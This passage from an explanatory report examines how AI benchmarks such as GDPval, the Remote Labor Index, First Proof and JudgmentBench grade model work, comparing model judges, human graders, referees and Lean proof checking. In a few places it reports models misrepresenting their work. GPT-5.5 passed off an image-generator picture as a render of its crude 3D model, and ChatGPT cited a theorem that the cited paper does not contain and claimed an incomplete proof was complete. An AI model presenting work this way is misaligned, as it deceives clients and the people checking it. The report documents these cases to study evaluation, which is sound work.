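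The judges may also all favor AI-written work in general, which a mixed panel can't cancel. The June version allows a rough check, because Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1,000 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,531, and under the usual Elo formula, a 531-point lead means winning about 96% of comparisons with the human work. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 300 points at most.

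The discrepancy could also have causes other than a shared bias. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 with its own software and allowed up to 250 turns per task. Elo ratings can also exaggerate large gaps. If the human work was compared mainly with work from weak models, its distance from GPT-5.5 depends on a series of other comparisons, and small errors in each add up. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis doesn't say how often the GDPval-AA judges agree with professionals, which would help to decide between these explanations.

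The scale no longer compares models with people. The current version sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600 points and rates every other model relative to it. Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval-AA from its overall index.

### When a model can replace an expert grader

The evidence is best for cases where a question has a definite answer and the judge is given it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions. They added 40 corrected questions from an older benchmark and had people mark 1,200 answers from six AI models as correct or incorrect. Then they had five of the models mark the same answers, with and without a correct solution to refer to.

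Without a correct solution to refer to, the models were good judges mainly of questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own attempt as a guide to choose between a right and a wrong answer, its agreement with the experts was excellent on questions it had answered correctly (a kappa of 0.86) and poor on the rest (0.16). Providing a solution written by an expert largely fixed this problem. Even a small model given such solutions could outperform GPT-4o working without them.

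Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the solution. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa was 0.69 with the experts' solutions, 0.46 with no solution and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong solutions are a practical danger because benchmark makers sometimes let a model write the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 40 answers that GPT-4 had supplied for the older benchmark.

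Current models can answer far more financial questions than the old ones in this experiment, but a benchmark for the best models needs tasks that those models find hard, and the judges are usually models of about the same ability. The researchers also dropped the 14% of answers on which the human markers reached no clear verdict. Real professional work contains many such cases, and a judge would presumably agree with experts less often on them.

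GDPval-AA resembles the condition without a solution, because its judges see two models' attempts and the reference files but no expert's finished work. A judge that doesn't know a tax rule needed for a correct payroll may choose the neater spreadsheet. OpenAI's automatic grader is in a better position, because one of the two deliverables always comes from an expert and the rubric can specify what matters. But the grader isn't supposed to assume that the expert's version is correct, since the comparison is meant to test whether the model did better.

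Two results from 2026 are more favourable to model judges. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three question-and-answer tests with a newer model, chosen for its agreement with human judgement. Most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, and none moved by more than 2.7. So the choice of judge made little difference, at least on tests of this sort.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) examined the common worry that pairwise comparisons reward style over substance. Using tests with known answers, they found that rankings based on pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. A judge can therefore make many individual mistakes and still put the models in the right order. Suppose model A does better work than model B on 60% of tasks, and a judge identifies the better work 74% of the time. The judge will prefer A in about 55%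 of comparisons, which is a smaller lead but still puts A first if there are enough tasks.

This works only if the mistakes fall equally on both models. If the same judge also gave B a ten-point bonus for its style, B would win 55% of the comparisons and rank first. More comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain. A good ranking on questions with known answers also can't prove that the judge would rank legal memos or stage plans correctly, because which memo or plan is better is often a matter of professional opinion.

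Model judges can miss a fault that matters to human experts, even when they are evidently capable of looking for it. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, learned from preference studies that experts often chose between two thorough answers by looking for invented facts. Artificial Analysis had been grading Harvey's tasks with model judges and a rubric. After these studies, it added a separate check in which one model lists possible fabrications and another tries to dismiss them. A document with a serious fabrication now scores zero, however many rubric points it earns.

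For many purposes, the alternative to a model judge is no grading at all. The top 15 places on the November leaderboard include several models twice, at different settings. Having experts grade all 15 entries by GDPval's full procedure would cost about $2.6 million at median wages, or about $170,000 per entry, and nobody is likely to pay that much to test whether a slower setting improves a model's output. Expert grading is also impractical for a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a prompt by next week.

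Repeatability is a more limited advantage of automated grading. A laboratory in another country can run the same judge with the same instructions, but it could not reassemble OpenAI's experts. The same judge may still grade the same work differently each time, which is why OpenAI's service grades every submission three times. Companies also retire old models, so a judge may become unavailable. Artificial Analysis has changed both its judges and its rating scale since the first version of GDPval-AA, so readers can't directly compare a rating from January with one from November.

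Experts agree with one another only moderately, so their record doesn't justify dismissing automatic graders either. A grader that reaches about 70% of the experts' chance-corrected agreement is clearly picking up real differences in the work. It could still consistently favour certain models, but a fairly small number of expert verdicts would reveal a large bias. Having experts grade one comparison on each of 200 tasks would cost about $17,000 at median wages. That would be enough to detect a bias of 13 points, the difference that the outside run found, provided that the experts and the automatic grader judged the same files.

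## The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), released in October 2025 by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has graders decide whether a client would accept an AI system's work in place of a freelancer's. GDPval's graders instead choose which of two files they prefer. RLI's graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with about 71% for GDPval's, but the difference is weaker evidence about the graders than it seems.

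### Old jobs, bought from freelancers

Most of the 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They discarded more than half of the 550 samples and added a few dozen projects from other sources, mainly work they found online and used with its creators' permission.

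Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. In one, the client supplies pictures of a new earbud design and wants 3D models and five short animations of its features. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few huge jobs raise the averages. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and about a sixth of the projects have no completion time. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) find the times fairly believable because they rise and fall with the prices. Brand and Burnham are less sure that paying freelancers $41 was enough to get realistic tasks from them.

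Unlike GDPval's tasks, these were not written by experts for a benchmark. They are protected against contamination because the briefs had never been public. Mazeika and colleagues published ten projects as examples, kept the other 230 private, and said they would use those 230 for all measurements. The published scores don't match this. GPT-5.5's score of 6.25%, for example, is exactly 15 projects out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The scores therefore seem to include the ten public projects, which could contribute up to 4.2 percentage points.

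### Which work is missing

The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders can't view in a web browser, such as desktop software. To protect personal information, they excluded most legal work. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many involve video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio or architecture.

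Brand and Burnham criticise this mix. They argue that the benchmark leans towards multimedia because graders have to be able to see or hear the result, and that there is far more remote labour than it represents. Mazeika and colleagues concede that a model could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. But they maintain that their mix is closer to real freelancing than that of earlier benchmarks, which concentrate on software, research and writing. They support this by comparing their mix with the names of Upwork's categories, which gives rare kinds of job the same weight as common ones. They acknowledge in an appendix that the jobs themselves are more skewed towards software.

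The researchers lowered the scores by excluding content writing and related categories, where AI could already do many of the projects. This suits a benchmark meant to track progress on unsolved work, but it means the score isn't the share of freelance work that AI can do. For example, if the excluded categories made up a fifth of all projects, a model that could do half of those and scored 2.5% on the rest could do 12% of the total.

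### The reasonable client

Another project asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The grader first reads the brief and looks at the freelancer's 3D model and pictures. She then opens the AI's files in a web-based viewer and chooses one of three grades:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is much worse in quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
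2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is also better overall.

The grader writes a justification and may stop early after finding a flaw that makes the work unusable. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the grader has to forgive similar ones in the AI's. Three graders judge each piece of work independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

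Graders judge each project as a whole. In early trials, the researchers found that a design could satisfy every item on a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. However, the three grades have no obvious place for work that is somewhat weaker than the freelancer's but that a client would still accept.

It isn't clear how expert the graders are. Mazeika and colleagues call them "trained workers and subject experts" but don't say how many of each they used, or whether an architect judges the floor plans. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, calls them all trained experts. The graders know which work is the AI's, and their training covers typical AI mistakes. This helps them find faults, but it could make them stricter with the AI than a client would be.

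A verdict takes 11.4 minutes on average, with a suggested limit of 20. Three verdicts on all 240 projects therefore take about 137 hours, compared with about 3,600 hours to test one model with GDPval's full procedure.

The researchers rechecked all the work the graders had accepted. They also re-examined 50 randomly chosen cases for good work that the graders had wrongly rejected, and found none. With so few cases, the true error rate among rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. At that rate, the leading system's true score would have been about 8%.

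### Why the graders agreed so often

Manus, a commercial AI agent, scored highest in the first round, completing six projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two.

Mazeika and colleagues give no formula for the 94.4% agreement. It presumably means that two graders of the same work gave the same accept-or-reject verdict 94.4% of the time. But with nearly everything failing, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. How much depends on how often an individual grader accepts something, which the paper doesn't report:

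| Share of work each grader accepts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if observed agreement is 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |

The share can't be below 2.8%, because every disagreement involves one acceptance. Based on the published figures, the graders' agreement on which work was good could have been barely better than chance, or about as high as that of GDPval's graders, whose kappa is roughly 0.39.

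Most of the early work failed obviously, so the low kappas in the table don't mean that the graders were careless. Of the AI deliverables analysed, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Graders who all reject that video really agree, but their agreement doesn't show how they would judge a ring that looks almost professional.

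A second set of gradings helps test this explanation. To rank the AI systems against each other, the researchers showed graders two AI versions of the same project and asked which was closer to acceptable and which was better overall. Both versions had usually failed, so graders could no longer decide just by spotting an obvious failure. Two graders gave the same answer (one version, the other or neither) only 56.9% of the time. They chose opposite versions in 5.9% of cases, and in the remaining 37.2% only one of them had a preference. GDPval's formula gives half credit for these last cases, which brings agreement to 75.5%, only about five points above the figure for GDPval's graders. Most of the difference in agreement between the two benchmarks therefore disappears when the RLI's graders also have to make comparisons.

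Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less often as AI work improved, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. It is unknown whether agreement has fallen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports newer models' results, gives no new figure, and Scale Labs' page still shows the original 94.4%. Brand and Burnham note that the benchmark's makers also haven't said how many people judge each project in the later rounds.

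A new figure for agreement between graders would be much more informative than the old one. If graders accept about 16% of a model's work, they would agree only 73% of the time by chance, so 94% agreement would now be impressive. With a kappa of 0.27, agreement would drop to about 81%.

### Better models and less obvious failures

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July 2026 that the best score had risen to 16.1%, a provisional figure for Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%, which is consistent with 38 of 240 projects.

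| AI system | Automation rate | Projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (first round) | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |

Scale Labs publishes no margins of error, so the ranges in the last column are estimated as if the projects were a random sample. The rise since the first round is far too large to be due to chance, but the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

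The rise may be partly due to the models getting more time, software and money. In the first round, the computer-use set-up stopped after an hour by default, and no model could spend more than $30 on a project. Brand and Burnham suspected that these limits understated what the models could do. The index's makers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and extended the time limit, but that Claude Opus 4.5 had still scored only about 4%. The three newest models had a better set-up still, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each model's drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety reports no older model's score under these conditions, so the effect of the new set-up remains unknown. But Opus 4.8 had the same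 tools as Fable 5 and completed about half as many projects.

The failures have also become harder to spot. For an apartment redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, supposedly made from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, and GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator instead. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

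The Center for AI Safety tested whether an automatic judge could grade such work. It built an AI agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them, then adjusted the agent's strictness until its acceptance rate for four older systems matched the human graders' combined rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the agent accepted far too much work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

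The test treats the human verdicts as correct, though convincing fakes can fool people too, especially in eleven minutes. Rechecking every accepted project, as the researchers did in the first round, would catch many such mistakes. This was easy with a handful of acceptances per model and would still be feasible with 38, but the Center for AI Safety doesn't say whether anyone rechecked those.

### Passing a threshold and winning a comparison

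The automation rate shows how often a model's work is good enough, while a win rate shows how often it is better than something else. Suppose that a client accepts any logo worth at least 70 points out of 100, that a freelancer's logos are worth 75, and that three generations of a model produce the following work:

| Model | Quality | Client accepts | Beats the previous model | Beats the freelancer |
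|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30 | 0% | – | 0% |
| Middle | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Newest | 72 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The acceptance rate stays at 0% through the 30-point improvement from the oldest model to the middle one, then jumps to 100% with a further gain of 12 points. The newest model's work satisfies every client but is never judged better than the freelancer's. Real work varies in quality, so real scores change more gradually, but they still understate some improvements and exaggerate others.

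In the first RLI results, for example, the automation rates of Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by only four projects, and both systems failed on more than 97% of the projects. In direct comparisons between AI systems, Manus was 98 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Newer models also generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, although almost none of the work was acceptable yet.

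At the launch, Scale AI wrote that the data didn't support fears of imminent, widespread automation. The 2.5% score was good evidence of what AI agents could do for clients in 2025, but it didn't measure how much of the rejected work was close to acceptable, and within nine months the best score was six times as high.

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects (at a lower reasoning setting). The grading methods can't explain most of this gap, because the RLI also compares the AI's work with a professional's, and its makers treat the automation rate as a rate of wins and ties.

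Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the contrast partly to GDPval's instructions being more detailed than the briefs for real freelance work. This is doubtful because the RLI's makers edited their briefs to include everything needed to do the job. Brand and Burnham point to longer projects and to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the second reason holds up better than the first.

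Asking whether work is acceptable can be a more lenient test than asking whether it matches or beats an expert's. In OpenAI's sample of GPT-5's GDPval work that lost to the expert's, about 71% was acceptable or better. If all of its winning and tied work was usable too, about 82% of GPT-5's work would have counted as acceptable, compared with the 39% that won or tied.

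## Research mathematics: unpublished problems graded by mathematicians

Experts should agree more often about a mathematical proof than about a logo, because a proof's validity isn't supposed to depend on the reader's taste. In 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI models on questions from unpublished research, and their referees almost always agreed. But each verdict took hours of a specialist's time, and the group could use each question only once.

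### Olympiad proofs in 2025

Many mathematics benchmarks check only a final answer. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, requires a number or formula that a computer can check. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the 2025 study of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, four people marked the whole argument. The exam has six problems worth seven points each. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%.

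School mathematics competitions have quickly become much less of a challenge for AI models. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, scored about 91.9% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-level proof problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tests.

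### Ten questions with sealed answers

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but hadn't published the proofs. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem.

The eleven mathematicians first tried about 20 questions on Gemini and ChatGPT. They kept a question only if the models interpreted it correctly from a one-page statement and didn't turn up an earlier answer they had missed. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but OpenAI still stored the questions for 30 days and Google for three. On 5 February they published the questions and uploaded their solutions in encrypted form, which committed them to those solutions without revealing what they were. They released the solutions on 13 February,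 a deliberately short deadline. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians, told Scientific American that she and a coauthor had taken longer than a week to solve her own problem.

Anyone could enter, and the models could search the internet. The organisers asked for full transcripts and expected the AI to work without mathematical ideas from people, but they didn't enforce this or grade the entries. They said that ten questions without a marking scheme were not yet a benchmark.

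The answers were less secret than the organisers had intended. Martin Hairer had once posted a rough sketch of the proof for question 1 on his home page, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof. On question 10, the best trial answer was more efficient than the question author's own solution, but she then found the trial answer's main idea in an older paper.

### The first results

OpenAI initially believed that six of its ten attempts were probably correct. Its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies a model should retry, asked it to clarify proofs after experts commented, and chosen the best of several attempts. Google's agent, Aletheia, worked without this kind of help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged and emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the solutions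 came out. Aletheia solved six problems, according to the majority verdicts of their experts.

Google's score of six counts every question solved by at least one of two versions of Aletheia, which individually solved four and five. For question 7, one version wrote a correct proof and the other a critically flawed one, so someone who couldn't tell which was correct would have gained little from having both.

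OpenAI later reduced its count to five. Together, the two companies' lists cover eight of the ten questions. In the Harvard article *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz gives a more cautious total of "at least six" and reports that some submissions were nearly impossible to check.

### How closer reading changed the verdicts

OpenAI changed its mind about its attempt at question 2 within six days and dropped it, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI doesn't describe the error, but the organisers' trial runs show how an answer to this question can mislead. The question requires a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some trial answers gave a separate function for each member, which is much easier and already well known. Only some of these answers made clear that they solved a weaker problem.

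Feng and colleagues describe how experts judged Aletheia's proof for question 8, which asks whether one can always smooth out the corners and edges of a flat-faced surface in four-dimensional space while preserving a geometric property. Before the deadline, three outside specialists judged the proof correct. Then a mathematician at Google expressed doubts, and the company asked for more opinions. In the final count, published twelve days after the deadline, five of seven experts accepted the proof. The other two, a specialist and a mathematician from a neighbouring field, considered it incomplete.

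The experts' doubts were about the step that extends the smoothing from the corners along the edges. The organisers' trial answers had gone wrong at about the same place. None of the seven experts said that Aletheia's argument contained an error, but they disagreed about how much detail a proof needs to count as publishable after minor revisions, which was Google's standard for a correct answer.

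A panel of three could have missed this disagreement or reached the opposite verdict. Of the 35 such panels that could be drawn from the seven experts, 10 would accept the proof unanimously, 20 would accept it two to one, and 5 would reject it.

### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. The rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) required each system to use only publicly available models and to attempt all ten problems within 24 hours, without human help. Entrants also had to let the organisers publish their systems' code, logs and answers. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three academic teams entered harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and combine or check their work.

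The problems came from new contributors, who agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. Their proofs could be up to eight pages long, and another expert checked each one. The contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, through a service that stored no data. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers used. The benchmark therefore favours problems that are hard for AI, and its scores don't show what share of all research questions AI can answer.

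The referees met at Harvard for two days. They knew each submission only by an animal name. Two or three referees graded each one as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. A gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without seeing the correction themselves. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict per submission, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

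The referees graded holistically, but they agreed far more often than GDPval's experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which presents another AI system for mathematics, lists all 100 of the referees' recommendations. They split over whether to pass a submission in only one of 39 cases. Pairs of referees agreed 98% of the time, against 51% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.95, compared with roughly 0.39 for GDPval.

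The comparison makes the mathematicians' grading look somewhat more consistent than it was. They worked in the same place and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, although the organisers told them to make their own judgments. Some submissions were also hopeless, but these explain little of the agreement, because kappa is still about 0.94 without Princeton's system, which was by far the weakest.

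If all 30 referees worked for the full two days, the average report took about five hours, compared with 109 minutes for a GDPval expert's first verdict on a task. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The referees noticed that the AI systems often explained routine steps carefully and hurried over the hard ones, so polished routine passages help little in deciding whether to trust the rest.

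First Proof takes donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. It says the money comes without conditions and doesn't pay its editors, though some of it supports the referees' research.

### Right answer, wrong proof

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. But the method is nonsense, because cancelling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. A grader who sees only the answer "1/4" can't tell whether the student knows how to simplify fractions.

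The same thing happened at research level in June. Problem 5 asked for a proof or disproof that a randomly disturbed system has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT correctly concluded that it does and claimed a complete proof. But it cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, which ChatGPT had called the key point, when the theorem holds only for almost every one. All three referees rejected the proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have struggled to find the error.

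ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, reached the same conclusion by a new approach, and all three referees called its proof essentially flawless. A grader who compared only the conclusions would have given both systems full marks, but a random guess would also have had a 50% chance of full marks.

On problem 4, ChatGPT claimed to quote a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The theorem was essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it. To catch this, a grader has to know or look up the literature as well as follow the logic.

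Using models instead of mathematicians to grade this work is risky. In *QEDBench* (2026), several models gave university-level proofs higher marks than human experts did, one by up to 0.36. For scale, the experts gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

Thirty reviewers graded a third round at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as correct.

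| Round | System | Problems passed, out of 10 | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | 4 | – |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 |

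ProofCouncil might have passed a seventh problem in June if a fault in OpenAI's service hadn't prevented it from submitting an answer. Timeouts also disrupted part of Princeton's run. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model but solved fewer problems than Astra alone, so a harness doesn't guarantee a better result. Humanize used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download.

The negative marks were meant to make AI systems admit failure rather than waste a referee's time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that believes its proof has a probability *p* of being correct can then expect:

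expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

It should submit the proof only if *p* is above one half. Siege withheld five answers and submitted five, three of which were correct. Astra submitted all ten and got seven right. Withholding answers gave the referees less to read, but Siege's submitted proofs were no more reliable than Astra's in this very small sample.

The scores suggest substantial progress since June, especially as the human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. But the problems were new and the scoring had changed, so comparing the rounds gives only a rough measure of progress. With only ten problems, a score of 7 is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%.

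Correct proofs still had faults. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations and that a third of ProofCouncil's received negative marks for exposition.

Astra's ten proofs cost $36 to produce. The reviewers had a combined 60 working days for at most 45 submissions, so checking ten proofs took roughly 13 days of expert time.

### Questions that work only once

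First Proof publishes its problems and solutions after each round, so outsiders can inspect them, but it can't use the problems again. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. The organisers therefore need new contributors as well as new referees. They plan another round for January 2027.

A later result on the June problems shows why old questions are a poor basis for comparing systems. In October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reported that its system, Ansatz, had passed all ten in a September run, including problem 4, on which no system had made substantial progress in June. The developers blocked web access during the run, but the solutions had been public for three months, and outsiders can't check whether the underlying model had seen them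 in training. One of the ten passes was for a partial answer, and a person intervened before the system solved problem 4. First Proof's referees did not review Ansatz's proofs. Its ten passes therefore can't be compared directly with ProofCouncil's six.

The used problems can still help test automatic graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the June referee reports into a test in which graders have to find the errors that the mathematicians found. The test includes only submissions on which the referees agreed, so it can't show how a grader would handle a disputed proof like Aletheia's.

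### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of the refereeing by having a proof written in a formal language that a program such as Lean can check. Someone first translates the theorem into Lean's language, and a person or an AI model then writes a proof in which every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. Lean checks each step mechanically, so confident writing doesn't affect the result. It would not accept ChatGPT's imaginary theorem without a proof.

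A successful Lean check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and any stated assumptions. Users still have to make sure that the file contains no placeholders for missing steps, because Lean can process them without reporting an error.

They also have to check that the statement is the right one. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two odd numbers, *a* and *b*, is even, but types *a* + *a* instead of *a* + *b*. Lean will accept a proof, because twice any whole number is even, but the intended theorem remains unproved. At research level, such a slip may be hard to spot among pages of definitions. In June, UCLA's system responded to problem 4 by proving a different, weaker theorem. A formal version of that proof could have passed Lean's check without answering the question.

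This became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Reading the about 216 results without a complete Lean proof would take nearly 300 days of expert time at the pace of First Proof's October reviewers.

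Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem is new. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes an AI system for research mathematics, lists rediscoveries of known results among the system's failures, along with missing assumptions and proofs of weaker versions. A formal proof can also be hard to learn from. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how its author then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable argument. Judging whether the result was new required a literature search, which found no earlier solution.

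### When a checker can replace the referees

A proof checker can replace referees if the benchmark's makers fix the formal statement in advance and only want to know whether a model can prove or disprove it. People then have to check the statement only once, however many models attempt it. Adamczewski and Bloom take this approach in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

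Open problems also make secrecy less important, because there is no known solution to leak. The makers can publish the problems and use each one until somebody solves it. A model may still draw heavily on published work, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution is original.

Referees are still needed when the question doesn't specify what counts as a good answer. Problem 9 in June asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of objects that they count. Three systems found different correct formulas. The referees considered ProofCouncil's the nicest of the AI answers but still more contrived than the human one. Lean could check that a formula gives the right numbers, but not whether it explains them naturally.

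Organisers can turn some of these expectations into formal conditions, but only if they anticipate how a model might evade them. Question 3 in February asked for a random process with a particular long-run behaviour, and the organisers ruled out "trivial" processes that used the desired formula as an ingredient. Some trial answers used the formula anyway, and others disguised it by substituting an equivalent one. A formal condition that banned only the original formula would have allowed the disguised answers.

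Checking whether a proof credits other people's work also requires a reader. On problem 2, ProofCouncil's solution followed a published paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. The proof was correct, so it passed under First Proof's rules, and a formal version could have passed Lean's check too. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately if a person had submitted it.

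## Overall judgement compared with checklists

First Proof's referees gave each proof a single verdict and almost always agreed. Legal and medical writing leaves more room for opinion, so benchmark makers in those fields have to decide whether to ask experts for an overall verdict or write a rubric and add up the points. In the most direct comparison so far, lawyers' overall preferences followed the intended quality of legal documents more closely than their rubric scores did, though largely because the better documents were longer. In medicine, where rubrics are the leading method, an answer can contain a dangerous mistake without losing any points.

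### Fifty-one lawyers, two methods

For *JudgmentBench*, researchers from Stanford University, Snorkel AI and Harvey had 51 lawyers grade AI-written answers to 30 tasks from Harvey's private test set, BigLaw Bench. One task is to make a clause in a warrant agreement more favourable to the client. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. According to the paper, 11 came from two large firms, and Snorkel recruited the other 40, whose backgrounds were more varied. In its announcement, however, Snorkel says the lawyers came from major US law firms.

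The researchers needed documents whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels, asking it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. "Intended quality" means the level requested. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. When GPT-5.4 chose between excellent and good answers, it picked the excellent one 69% of the time, so the difference was often hard to see.

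For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so each lawyer used both methods but never on the same task.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
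| Median time per judgement | 4.7 min | 1.9 min |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pooling judgements makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is for a single judgement. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Single comparisons matched the intended order only 12.7 percentage points more often than single rubric scores did (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19 points). Snorkel's summary of *JudgmentBench* gives the correlations but not the success rates for single judgements.

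The time saved depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, but ten make 45. At the median times, scoring ten answers with a rubric takes 47 minutes, while comparing every pair takes 86. However, an evaluator can usually rank ten answers with fewer comparisons.

### Longer answers looked better

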